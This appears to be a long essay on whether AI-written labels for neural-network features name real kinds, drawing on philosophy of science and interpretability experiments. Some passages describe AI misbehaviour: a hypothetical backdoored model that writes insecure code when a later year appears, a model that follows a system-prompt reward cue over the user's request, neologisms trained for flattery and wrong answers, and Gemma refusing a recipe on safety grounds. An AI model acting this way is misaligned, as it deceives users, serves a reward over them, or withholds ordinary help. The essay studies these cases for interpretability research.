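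Boyd accepts much of what Duhem, Hanson and Kuhn said about theory. He calls the basic methods of science, including how scientists classify things and assess observations, "profoundly theory-dependent". But he uses this to argue for realism. Scientists test a theory only against rivals they find plausible, and they judge plausibility by the theories they already accept. This could easily have led them astray, yet the method works. Boyd thinks the best explanation is that these background theories are approximately true. He grants that a sophisticated empiricist can accept everything except this conclusion and treat the theories as a record of which inferences have worked before.

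Either version helps the realist about labels. An explainer's dependence on concepts it already has need not be a defect, since those concepts may contain a lot of knowledge about which groupings of text matter. But this defense depends on the concepts' track record. Physicists' background theories have proved reliable in physics, the field where they are used, whereas an explainer's concepts have proved reliable mostly for predicting text, and trusting them to describe another network is a further step.

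### What would make a feature a kind

Boyd doesn't discuss neural networks either, but his account can be extended to a feature like the French one.

On this view, if a network has a feature for French, the feature's properties should cluster. The texts that activate it should share vocabulary, spelling and grammar, and strengthening it should make French words more likely. The properties need not resemble each other. A feature that is active on "cat" and makes "cute" more likely could be a single cluster, with the labels "cat" and "cute" describing different parts of it.

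Something in the network should also keep the properties together. Earlier layers might compute the feature from several separate signs of French, and later layers might use it to choose French words. Training would maintain this connection if breaking it made predictions worse. The patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw along random directions in BERT would not meet this condition, because nothing specific to those directions held the sentences together.

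Finally, the feature should support predictions about new inputs. If it stands for French, it should be active on French recipes and contracts that nobody used when writing the label.

The condition about a mechanism is the hardest to check. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether activations $h(x)$ represent a property $Z$, such as being in French:

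- *Information:* the mutual information $I(h(x); Z)$ is high enough that a simple classifier can learn to detect the property from the activations.
- *Use:* removing this information makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it.
- *Misrepresentation:* inserting the information where it doesn't belong makes the model more likely to mistake an input for one that has the property.

The French feature would pass the last test if strengthening it during an English conversation made the model respond as if the user were writing French. The Russian replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 look like a natural case of this, since the model seemed to mistake English speakers for Russian speakers. Passing all three tests would show that the model uses the information, which is much more than a detection score shows. Boyd also wants to know why the properties occur together.

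Other philosophers would drop the mechanism from the definition. Magnus (2014) argues in *NK≠HPC* that being one of Boyd's clusters is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind. *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, by Valero, identifies a kind's naturalness with its degree of projectibility, which is how well it supports generalizing from known cases to new ones. On that account, a category that predicted a feature's activity across enough varied text would need nothing more to count as natural. A mechanism would still matter for safety work, because researchers want to know what a model will do on inputs unlike any they have tried, and the mechanism gives them a reason to expect the pattern to continue.

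### The argument from convergence

Two hypotheses from AI research suggest that if the target model has its own categories, the interpreter will usually have words for them, although it might not.

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He defines an abstraction as a summary of a system that keeps the information relevant to things far away from it. For example, predicting how the air in a tire affects a car's handling requires knowing its pressure but not the path of each molecule. According to the hypothesis, most physical systems have summaries that are much smaller than a full description, and these are the concepts people typically use. A wide variety of minds and machines should therefore learn roughly the same ones.

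In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth adds that natural abstractions are approximately discrete. People who live near the equator may have no concept of snow, but two people who have one won't have concepts that differ only slightly. He points out that people can learn a word from a modest number of examples, which would be impossible if every slight variation were a possible meaning. If he is right, a label can be slightly off and still identify the right category, because there is no similar category to confuse it with.

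Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, are concerned with which inputs a network treats as similar. If $f(x)$ is the list of numbers that a network computes for input $x$, they measure similarity with an inner product:

$$K(x_i, x_j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$$

Two networks are aligned to the extent that their versions of $K$ agree. The hypothesis is that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data, even when some learn from images and others from text. One reason is that each added task rules out some representations that worked for the earlier ones. Another is that a larger network is more likely to be able to form the best representation. Huh and colleagues relate this to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

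Neither hypothesis is about labels, but together they suggest an argument:

1. The world has regularities that a fairly small set of categories captures, and these categories are useful for many different predictions.
2. Systems that learn to predict many things well come to use these categories.
3. The target model and the interpreter are both systems of this sort.
4. So they tend to use the same categories.
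5. The interpreter learned its words from people, who use these categories too and have named them.
6. So the interpreter tends to have a suitable word for a category that the target model uses.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to this conclusion. They treat both hypotheses, along with the theory of natural kinds, as versions of the claim that all sufficiently large networks learn universal concepts. They expect that, if this claim is true, unshared concepts will become less of a problem for interpretability as models grow.

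Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. The argument is that scientific theories predict so well that it would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Networks also predict unfamiliar data very well, so their representations probably correspond to something real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the same argument to explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts the activations at every layer and the activations pass Harding's tests, the explanation probably matches what the network does. Ordinary labels fall far short of this standard because each one predicts only when a single feature is active.

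The second premise is an empirical claim, which researchers test by comparing models. But even perfect agreement in the sense of Huh and colleagues would leave a gap before step 4. If $Q$ is any rotation of activation space, then

$$\langle Qf(x_i), Qf(x_j)\rangle = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$$

so two networks can agree completely about which inputs are similar while their features point in different directions. Groups of similar inputs would carry over, and French messages would sit close together in both networks. This is a good reason to expect agreement on broad categories. It's a weaker reason to expect agreement on where one category stops and the next begins, which is what many labels depend on.

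Another, less metaphysical explanation for any convergence is that the models have read much the same text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no consensus on what representations are converging to. The answer may hardly matter for labeling. A model that learns from horoscopes will predict them better if it tracks what they say about Scorpios. An interpreter that has read the same horoscopes will know the word, so "Scorpio" can be the right label even though astrology is false.

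Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, such as a direction in activation space, from its content, which is what it represents. A network can have a real vehicle whose content is not a natural kind. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, takes natural kinds to be the categories that would serve a wide range of agents with different aims and abilities, not only humans. On her account, the convergence of different agents on a category is part of what makes it a natural kind, so she does not have to explain how agents detect divisions that exist independently of them all.

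The comments on Wentworth's post also include a case that should worry the realist. Traditional Polynesian navigators imagine a third island besides the two they are sailing between, and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took it for an emergency refuge, which it can't be, because the island is sometimes entirely imaginary. The anthropologists lived in the same world as the navigators and had the same kind of brain, but they still applied a category of their own to the navigators' practice.

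A realist can answer that the mistake was discovered and that outsiders eventually understood the method. That seems right, but it supports only a modest version of the argument. Convergence makes the right category available to an interpreter but does not ensure that the interpreter picks it. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote "knowledge and understanding" even though it had the word "French" available.

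### The argument from kinship

Some interpreters share more with the target model than training data. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so it starts with the same concepts. Using a copy therefore seems to avoid the danger that the interpreter's categories will replace the target model's. Its descriptions would still be theory-laden, but the shared theory would make them more accurate.

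A copy would also share the target model's mistakes, which is an advantage when the copy is used to describe the target's activations. If the target model represents a sarcastic remark as sincere, a faithful description of its activation should use the word "sincere". The shared mistakes are a problem only when someone relies on the same copy to judge whether the target model was right.

Research on introspection suggests a way to test the argument. Williams and colleagues describe work by Binder and others, who defined privileged access as a model's ability to predict its own behavior better than a second model trained on its outputs. A similar test for verbalizers could give a copy of the target model and an equally capable model from another family the same training and the same activations to describe. If being the same model as the target helps, the copy should describe the activations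 more accurately.

The advantage may be smaller than it first appears. The verbalizer is a copy of the original model, but it receives the activation in place of a token's input, where the original would never encounter it. It therefore has to learn to read the activation there, and the same training also teaches it Claude Opus 4.5's way of describing texts. It can also guess well without reading the activation. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Robert Long's point that models already have a lot of information about systems like themselves from outside sources, so a model could produce a plausible self-description without any access to its own internals.

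They also report that Lederman and Mahowald distinguish noticing that something has changed one's internal state from identifying what was put there. According to Lederman and Mahowald, a prominent Anthropic experiment on introspection established only the noticing. An interpreter may therefore be unable to read the content of an activation even if it is the same model as the one it interprets, and it may fail to report the right concept even if it has that concept.

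### Kinds that change when people classify them

Boyd wrote his article in reply to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who thought realists were calling too many things natural kinds. Hacking's main examples were categories of people, which he later called interactive kinds. People who learn how others classify them may change how they see themselves and how they behave, which changes what is true of the category. Hacking concluded that human classification, not nature, sets the boundaries of such kinds.

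Boyd replies that realists can accept that classification affects the world. They deny only that it does so apart from ordinary causes. A diagnosis may change how a patient behaves by changing what the patient believes, and psychologists can study that process like any other. Present-day categories cannot change what people in the past were like. Boyd also doubts that these effects are obscure enough to make social knowledge impossible, since economists can still generalize about how unemployment affects wages. Wentworth similarly concedes in the comments on his post that an unnatural category can become natural if influential agents use it, because others then need it to predict what will happen.

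The dispute between Hacking and Boyd matters to the convergence argument, which would be very limited if it covered only categories like gold and snow. Much of the text that models learn from is about marriage, money and the law. If Boyd is right, such categories can support prediction even though people made them. But Hacking and Boyd were discussing people, and their dispute doesn't show that labeling a network changes it.

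### Patterns that people do not recognize

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Research on image classifiers suggested that the networks were responding to patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right answer on ordinary images. In a 2020 article, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether these patterns are real features of the world that humans fail to recognize or artifacts of how networks process data, somewhat like lens flare in a photograph, which comes from the camera and not the scene.

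Both possibilities are problems for the convergence argument. If the patterns are real but people have never noticed them, step 5 fails, because an interpreter that learned its words from people will have no word for them. If the patterns are artifacts, the first premise doesn't apply, because the categories don't come from regularities in the world.

The realist can reply that the target model still has its own categories in either case. Lens flare has causes and is predictable, and photographers need a word for it. An artifact could likewise be a kind in Boyd's sense, with the network's own processing as the mechanism, and a copied interpreter might even share the artifact. But this reply defends only the claim about target models. The claim about interpreters has to rest on an empirical bet that such patterns are rare or unimportant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat interpretability as depending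 on the conjecture that there are no important concepts humans cannot understand, and they offer no argument that it is true.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that past examples never settle which category to use. Something is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People who expect future emeralds to be green and people who expect them to be grue agree about all the evidence but disagree about the color of emeralds first examined after that date.

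The same problem applies to labels. Forty French texts fit the label "French" and the label "French in this sample and tax law everywhere else" equally well.

Quine and Boyd would say that background knowledge makes "French" the more plausible label, and that researchers can revise this judgment if new evidence goes against it. Unlike Goodman's emerald examiners, researchers can also test the odd label today by running the target model on tax law. The odd label is also implausible because the network has no information about which texts a researcher sampled.

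Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, sides with Goodman and goes further, arguing that "there are only relevant kinds", which people inherit by habit or devise for some purpose. Williams and colleagues reach a related conclusion about networks. The number of features researchers find depends on how they set up an SAE. One SAE might have a single feature for French, while another has separate features for French chat and French recipes. Many researchers treat this as a defect and keep looking for the true set of features. Williams and colleagues reply that science has no single correct level of description, since biologists study molecules, cells and ecosystems without having to decide which is real. They would judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports prediction, causal understanding and intervention.

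Boyd would accept those standards, and a realist can allow that both French chat and French in general are real groupings. Williams and colleagues disagree more sharply with Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that a network has a unique internal explanation. If Williams and colleagues are right, two interpreters can give different labels without either being wrong, so a difference between labels does not by itself show that one of them contains an imported category.

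Goodman's problem arises again when the odd condition is something the network can detect. Someone could train a model to write secure code when the prompt mentions one year and insecure code when it mentions a later one. Every example from the earlier year would fit the label "secure code", and an explainer would naturally choose that label. A researcher could expose the mistake with a single prompt, but only if they thought to change the year.

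## The view that theory-laden labels can still be tested

A researcher can test the label "secure code" by changing the year in the prompt, without knowing where the label came from. If the model then writes insecure code, the label is wrong, whether a person or an AI wrote it. On this view, the source of a label matters much less than whether the target model's behavior could show it to be false.

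In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context in which people discover a hypothesis from the context in which they justify it. Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld apply this distinction to NLAs in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A hypothesis can come from anywhere, but it needs separate justification, and a description that nobody can test remains a hypothesis.

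Some labels fail simple tests. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, studied SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using labels that OpenAI's o4-mini had written. One feature labelled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" was active on 96.67 percent of all tokens, which is enough to reject the label without a theory of o4-mini's concepts.

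A skeptic can reply that the 96.67 percent figure is itself a theory-laden measurement. Jerry Fodor and Paul Churchland debated the same difficulty in the 1980s, but about human observers rather than SAEs.

### Whether theory reaches perception

Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, argued that people don't simply see whatever their theories lead them to expect. If they did, no observation could refute a theory. His main example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. One line still looks longer even to people who have measured both and know they are equal.

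Fodor accepts that seeing involves inference. The visual system has to work out a three-dimensional scene from a flat image, so it needs assumptions about corners and distances. But he thinks the system is "encapsulated", meaning that it can use only a limited stock of assumptions and the viewer's other beliefs can't influence it. If he is right, two scientists with opposed theories can see the same result, and a scientist can see a prediction of a favorite theory fail. Their theories can still affect what they conclude, because belief draws on everything they know.

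Churchland (1988), in *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality*, replied that if people are all born with the same assumptions, the result is "a universal dogmatism", and their agreement is no sign that they are right. He also doubted that the assumptions are fixed, because people who wear lenses that invert their vision adjust in about a week. On the textbook account, even the Müller-Lyer illusion comes from learning to judge the size of distant objects.

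In *A Reply to Churchland's "Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality"*, published in the same issue of the journal, Fodor (1988) answered that nobody had claimed perception was free of bias. Assumptions about how solid objects project onto the retina are a bias, but they affect almost none of the disputes that scientists settle by looking. People can also discover and correct their own biases by relying on observations that those biases don't affect. Fodor thought that people wearing the lenses were recalibrating the link between eye and hand, which growing children have to do anyway. He saw no evidence that learning physics changes how things look.

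Neither philosopher was writing about AI. If the argument is extended to interpretability, Fodor's defense gives little support for the explainer's neutrality, because the explainer can draw on everything it has learned when it reads a set of texts. The explainer resembles the imaginary listener in Fodor's 1984 article, who can use any belief to make out a sentence and therefore tends to hear what they expect. A label is also a description, and Fodor was defending the neutrality of how things look, not of how people describe them.

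The target model's activity is much better protected from o4-mini's expectations. Once researchers have chosen an SAE, the number it computes for a new text doesn't depend on the label, so if the "climate change" feature is active on a cake recipe, o4-mini can't change that. Churchland's objection still applies to the SAE, since everyone who uses it assumes that features are sparse and linear. But that assumption has nothing to do with the climate, so it doesn't favor either side in a dispute about this label, and Fodor never claimed more neutrality than that.

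### Peering and interfering

Ian Hacking doubted that there are natural kinds, but he was a realist about much of what biologists see through microscopes. *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, argues that people learn to see through a microscope by doing things with it. Hacking's advice is "Don't just peer: interfere". For example, a biologist pushes a handmade glass needle through a cell wall, turns a screw, and watches fluid come out of the tip in the part of the cell she was aiming for. She then has a much better reason to believe that the part is really there.

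He also disputes the idea that everything seen through a microscope is loaded with theory. Building a microscope takes theory, but using one doesn't, and hardly any biologists know enough optics to satisfy a physicist. Any physical theory that is involved is independent of the cells. Microscopists can still be wrong. As late as the 1860s, they seriously debated whether certain globules were part of living tissue, and the globules turned out to be artifacts of the instrument.

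By analogy, researchers who use explainers and verbalizers are only peering. The closest equivalent to the needle is steering, in which researchers add a direction to the target model's activations, or subtract one, and watch how the output changes. The analogy is imperfect because the biologist's needle doesn't depend on optics, whereas researchers who steer with an SAE feature get their direction from the SAE. If the SAE has divided up the activations badly, that direction will be badly chosen. However, they read the result from the target model's output, which the people who trained the SAE can't arrange in advance.

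### Data, phenomena and independence

In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) question the common view that scientific theories predict and explain what people observe. They distinguish data from phenomena. In research on memory, the data are records such as error rates, and one phenomenon is the recency effect, people's tendency to remember the last items on a list especially well. The records depend on the particular participants and equipment, while the recency effect is stable enough to appear in many experiments. Theories of memory have to explain the effect but not each record.

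Their distinction also applies to features. A feature's activity on one text is a piece of data, and a stable tendency to respond to coffee would be a phenomenon. Ronge and colleagues found a good candidate in layer 18 of Llama, a feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on an English passage about a barista and on German and Japanese translations. When they turned it up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they turned it down, coffee disappeared from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Each of these observations relies on some theory, but it would be odd for all of them to go wrong in the same way.

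Data are much less useful if scientists use the theory under test to decide which data to trust. A test may rely on other theories, but it shouldn't rely on the one being tested. In Fodor's example, psychologists talk of observing reaction times as long as they take the clock for granted, but if they begin to suspect that the clock is broken, they can't use its display to check whether it works.

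For labels, this means a researcher testing the explainer's label can take the SAE for granted, but not the explainer's judgment as well. If one model writes the label, picks the test texts and grades the answers, the test relies on its idea of coffee three times. Šekrst and Geld propose a strict standard for NLAs, under which a check is independent only if the verbalizer's training could never have adapted to it. Reconstruction fails this standard because training rewards the verbalizer for it. They would also give a description partial credit, based on how many of its predictions about interventions come true.

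### Texas, a rabbit and a Russian speaker

Šekrst and Geld's example of a good test is an experiment that Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. As they describe it, Lindsey's team asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another and the output, suggested that a "Texas" feature became active on the way to the answer "Austin". The team then suppressed this feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had gone straight from Dallas to Austin, the swap should have made no difference.

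The features came from a second network that the researchers had trained to imitate Haiku with more readable parts, so the graph was strictly a hypothesis about that network. But Haiku itself produced the answer "Sacramento". If the second network misrepresented Haiku's computation, it would tend to predict effects that never appeared in Haiku.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on an NLA's description of a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and at the line break the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions, $z_{orig}$ and $z_{edit}$, into activations, and the researchers added the difference to the target model's activation $h$ at the line break:

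$$\Delta = AR(z_{edit}) - AR(z_{orig}), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to the activation. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. But the steering worked only about half the time, and the model wrote some strange verse, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

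When the researchers replaced the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. They suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer. Duhem said that a failed prediction can always be explained away, but they have some independent support for this explanation. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5 when they used an NLA trained on the layer where Lindsey's team had located the planning.

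The Russian replies from early versions of Opus 4.6 involved no steering. The NLA's descriptions of a Russian-speaking user led the researchers to the faulty training data. The researchers also changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt to remove an obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations that ended in five different languages, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

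This case best supports the view that a label's origin doesn't matter. Anyone can read the training examples and see that a Russian answer to an English prompt is a mistake, whatever concepts the verbalizer used. If its descriptions had mentioned Russian food instead, and the researchers had looked in the same place, they would have found the same examples. Retraining the model without those examples would test whether they caused the behavior, also without using the verbalizer.

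The discovery supports the label itself less strongly. Faulty examples of this kind could teach a model to represent the user as a Russian speaker, to recognize English translated from Russian, or simply to prepare a Russian reply. A description of any of these states could have led the researchers to the same data.

### What a successful intervention leaves open

Šekrst and Geld raise this problem about another of the NLA experiments. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the NLA's descriptions at the end of the reward instruction, changed "rewarded" to "penalized", and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and the effect was larger than that of steering with a random direction.

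The researchers consider this better evidence than the rhyme, because adding "mouse" to a description might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". Here they changed only the word for reward, and the model chose a different number. They conclude that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose. They also warn that the behavior is brittle and that they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

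Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but not that this makes it a belief. It could be a representation of the task instructions or a disposition toward a particular output, and either would respond to the steering in the same way.

Another possibility is that the steering only erased the information about the reward. This would also produce odd numbers, because the user had asked for an odd number and Opus 4.6 always gave one when the prompt didn't mention a reward. The comparison with a random direction makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out this more specific disruption.

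Bayes' rule shows why success alone can't decide between such explanations. For a label $L$, a rival label $R$ and a result $E$,

$$\frac{P(L \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid L)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(L)}{P(R)}$$

If both labels make the result equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the experiment does not change the odds between the labels, however striking the result. An intervention can therefore provide strong evidence that a state plays a causal role without providing any evidence for one label over another.

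The Texas feature is also open to other interpretations. Šekrst and Geld point out that an internal state active for Dallas, Houston and El Paso might represent Texas, that group of three cities, or large cities in the southern United States. The swap doesn't settle which interpretation is right, because the California feature supplied what the model needed to answer "Sacramento", and researchers only had to suppress whatever was leading it to "Austin".

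The reverse swap would be more informative. If researchers put the "Texas" feature into a question about Oakland, the label "Texas" predicts the answer "Austin", whereas "large southern cities" gives no reason to expect Austin over Atlanta. The swap would not rule out the group of three cities as a label, but researchers could test that label by asking about Marfa, a small town in Texas, and checking whether the feature is active.

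### Tests that separate rival labels

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof, and his performance satisfied a commission of experts. He could have been counting, or he could have been picking up cues from the questioner's posture. Both explanations predicted correct answers, so more correct answers couldn't decide between them. Their predictions differed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and as Šekrst and Geld recount, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans got the answer wrong in those cases.

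Ronge and colleagues did much the same with a feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee". Its activity suggested another label, the letters "coff". On an ordinary text about coffee, both labels predict activity, and both predict that turning the feature down will make the model less likely to write "coffee". To separate the two labels, the researchers used the prompt "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the". The model normally continued with "coffin", but with the feature turned down it used other words, such as "casket". A feature for references to coffee should have had no effect on this sentence. Since the model could still refer to a coffin by another name, the feature seems to track the letters and not the idea of a coffin.

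Another feature studied by Ronge and colleagues shows how easily a researcher could stop testing a label too soon. The feature was labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". When they turned it down in a prompt about chemical experiments, the model dropped its advice about protective glasses, which fit the label. But when they turned it down in a prompt about photography, the model avoided the word "exposure" there too and wrote about the way a picture looks. The feature was also active on "exposure" in all its senses. The researchers caution that the label may not be the only problem, since the SAE may have merged several concepts or the steering may have failed.

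Tests can also show that a distinction between labels has little basis in what the features respond to. Llama's layer 18 had five coffee features, with labels ranging from café culture to wine and coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label and measured how active all five features were on every term. The feature with the matching label was the most active for only two of the five sets of terms.

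A failed test is also hard to interpret. Llama completed "My favorite sport is" with baseball. With a tennis feature turned up to strength 1, it answered soccer, and it wrote about tennis only at strength 2. A researcher who tried only strength 1 might have rejected a good label. Researchers can guard against this by testing a range of strengths, provided they don't report only the results that support the label.

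A similar approach could distinguish between the explanations of the experiment with odd and even numbers. A belief, unlike an instruction, leads to different actions when the goal changes. Researchers could repeat the steering but ask the model for whichever kind of number earns the lowest reward. If the edited state is a belief that even numbers bring a penalty, the model should now choose an even number. If it is an instruction to avoid even numbers, or a disposition to produce odd ones, the model should still choose an odd number. If the steering only erased the information about the reward, the model should have no consistent preference.

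## The view that machine concepts need new words

Ronge and colleagues could replace the label "references to coffee" with the letters "coff" because somebody had thought of that alternative. Testing can't supply the right label, only show that a proposed one is wrong. If the target model has a concept that English has no word for, researchers could reject one English label after another without ever identifying the concept.

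Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect this to happen often. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect even concepts that look shared to differ on close inspection. Their best-known example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts, and AlphaGo won. If the move came from a general pattern that AlphaGo recognized, people still have no name for it.

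Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose coining new words, or neologisms, as a remedy. A good neologism applies often enough to be useful and excludes enough to be informative. New words might also keep researchers from seeing what they hope to see. In 2017, OpenAI found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and his colleagues would write $\text{sentiment}_M$, with an M for machine, as a reminder that the network's category probably differs from the human one in ways that nobody has worked out.

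### Training a new word into a model

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a token $w$ with an embedding $E_w$ and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Each training example has a prompt $x$ that contains the new word, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Training adjusts only the new embedding:

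$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\left[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\right]$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the chosen response becomes more likely, both relative to the rejected one and in absolute terms. The word therefore comes to stand for whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. When a prompt doesn't contain the word, the model behaves exactly as before.

One experiment used length instructions such as "Ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words", which Gemma 2B, a small Google model, ignored. The researchers replaced "Ensure" with the new word and trained that word on 700 instructions. The chosen responses were ones that a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had revised until they were the right length, and the rejected ones were Gemini's first attempts. On new instructions, Gemma never produced an answer of the required length without the new word,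 but often did with it. Its tiramisu recipe was 344 words too short without the new word. With it, the recipe was long enough but wrongly called for separate layers of milk, coffee and egg.

In another experiment, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69 percent chance of finding the number within 10 guesses and over 99 percent within 40. Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20 percent even after 100 guesses. A new word, trained on second and later answers that differed from the earlier ones, made its guesses much more varied.

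English already has words for length and variety, and the researchers present both experiments as ways of communicating human concepts to a machine. The results show that an embedding can convey an instruction that ordinary words failed to convey to a small model, but not that the model has concepts people lack. *Concept Tokens* (2026) doesn't show this either, because it trains a new embedding on a collection of definitions and so starts from a concept people can already define.

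A third experiment comes closer. Gemma graded its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a word, $\text{good}_M$, on the difference between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When they asked for "extremely" $\text{good}_M$ answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" $\text{good}_M$. The higher-rated group tended to be effusive, and the example they print from the lower-rated group is a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. The effect is small, but it reveals something about Gemma's standards that the word "good" would have hidden, although the researchers still had to describe what they found in English.

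### Asking a model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained seven new words into Gemma 3 4B for behaviors such as giving short answers, flattering the user or being wrong. To get the model to explain the words, they asked it for synonyms and gave it a twelve-question questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the questionnaire answers into one long description.

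To check an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured the behavior. If $b$ is the model's ordinary score, $t$ the score of the training examples and $x$ the score with the explanation, the result is the share of the gap that the explanation closes:

$$\frac{x - b}{t - b}$$

| Behavior | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
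| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well, which suggests that a paragraph of ordinary English can express most of what these words mean. But Gemini wrote the final versions with access to Gemma's answers. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like" it just detected how often the word came up.

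Single words did much worse, and some of the synonyms may reflect where training started more than what it added. The embedding for wrong answers began as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The embedding for short answers began as "accurate", and Gemma gave "exact", "precise" and "identical". This doesn't always happen. The embedding for long answers also began as "accurate", but Gemma gave "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy".

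In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as one of its synonyms for the new word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it makes the models answer more briefly, but people don't understand it that way.

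### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Those seven words all stood for behaviors that the researchers had chosen and could name. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that nobody had named in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept explains why it prefers that line to a worse one, and that the concept is a direction $v$ in activation space. If $z_t^+$ is the activation after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ the activation after $t$ moves of the worse one, then

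$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t$$

They searched for a $v$ that satisfied this inequality and had few nonzero entries. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. They used only positions in which a version of AlphaZero disagreed with a clearly stronger version about the best move.

Most of the resulting directions were useless or familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in positions exemplifying it, which removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then tested whether $v$ was easier to build from directions found in AlphaZero's games than from those found in human games, and removed 27.1 percent of the rest. The second filter is a rough measure of novelty. AlphaZero's network processed both sets of games, so the filter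 shows that human games make less use of a direction, not that no human has the idea.

Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, four of the world's best players, took part. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts, still without being told what those concepts were.

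The four players' scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Together they answered 13 of 52 puzzles correctly before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it, where "correctly" means they chose AlphaZero's move. The fourth player improved by one puzzle. No comparison group studied random positions, although the researchers had made that comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero. The new puzzles may also have been easier. One player found AlphaZero's move for a concept before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

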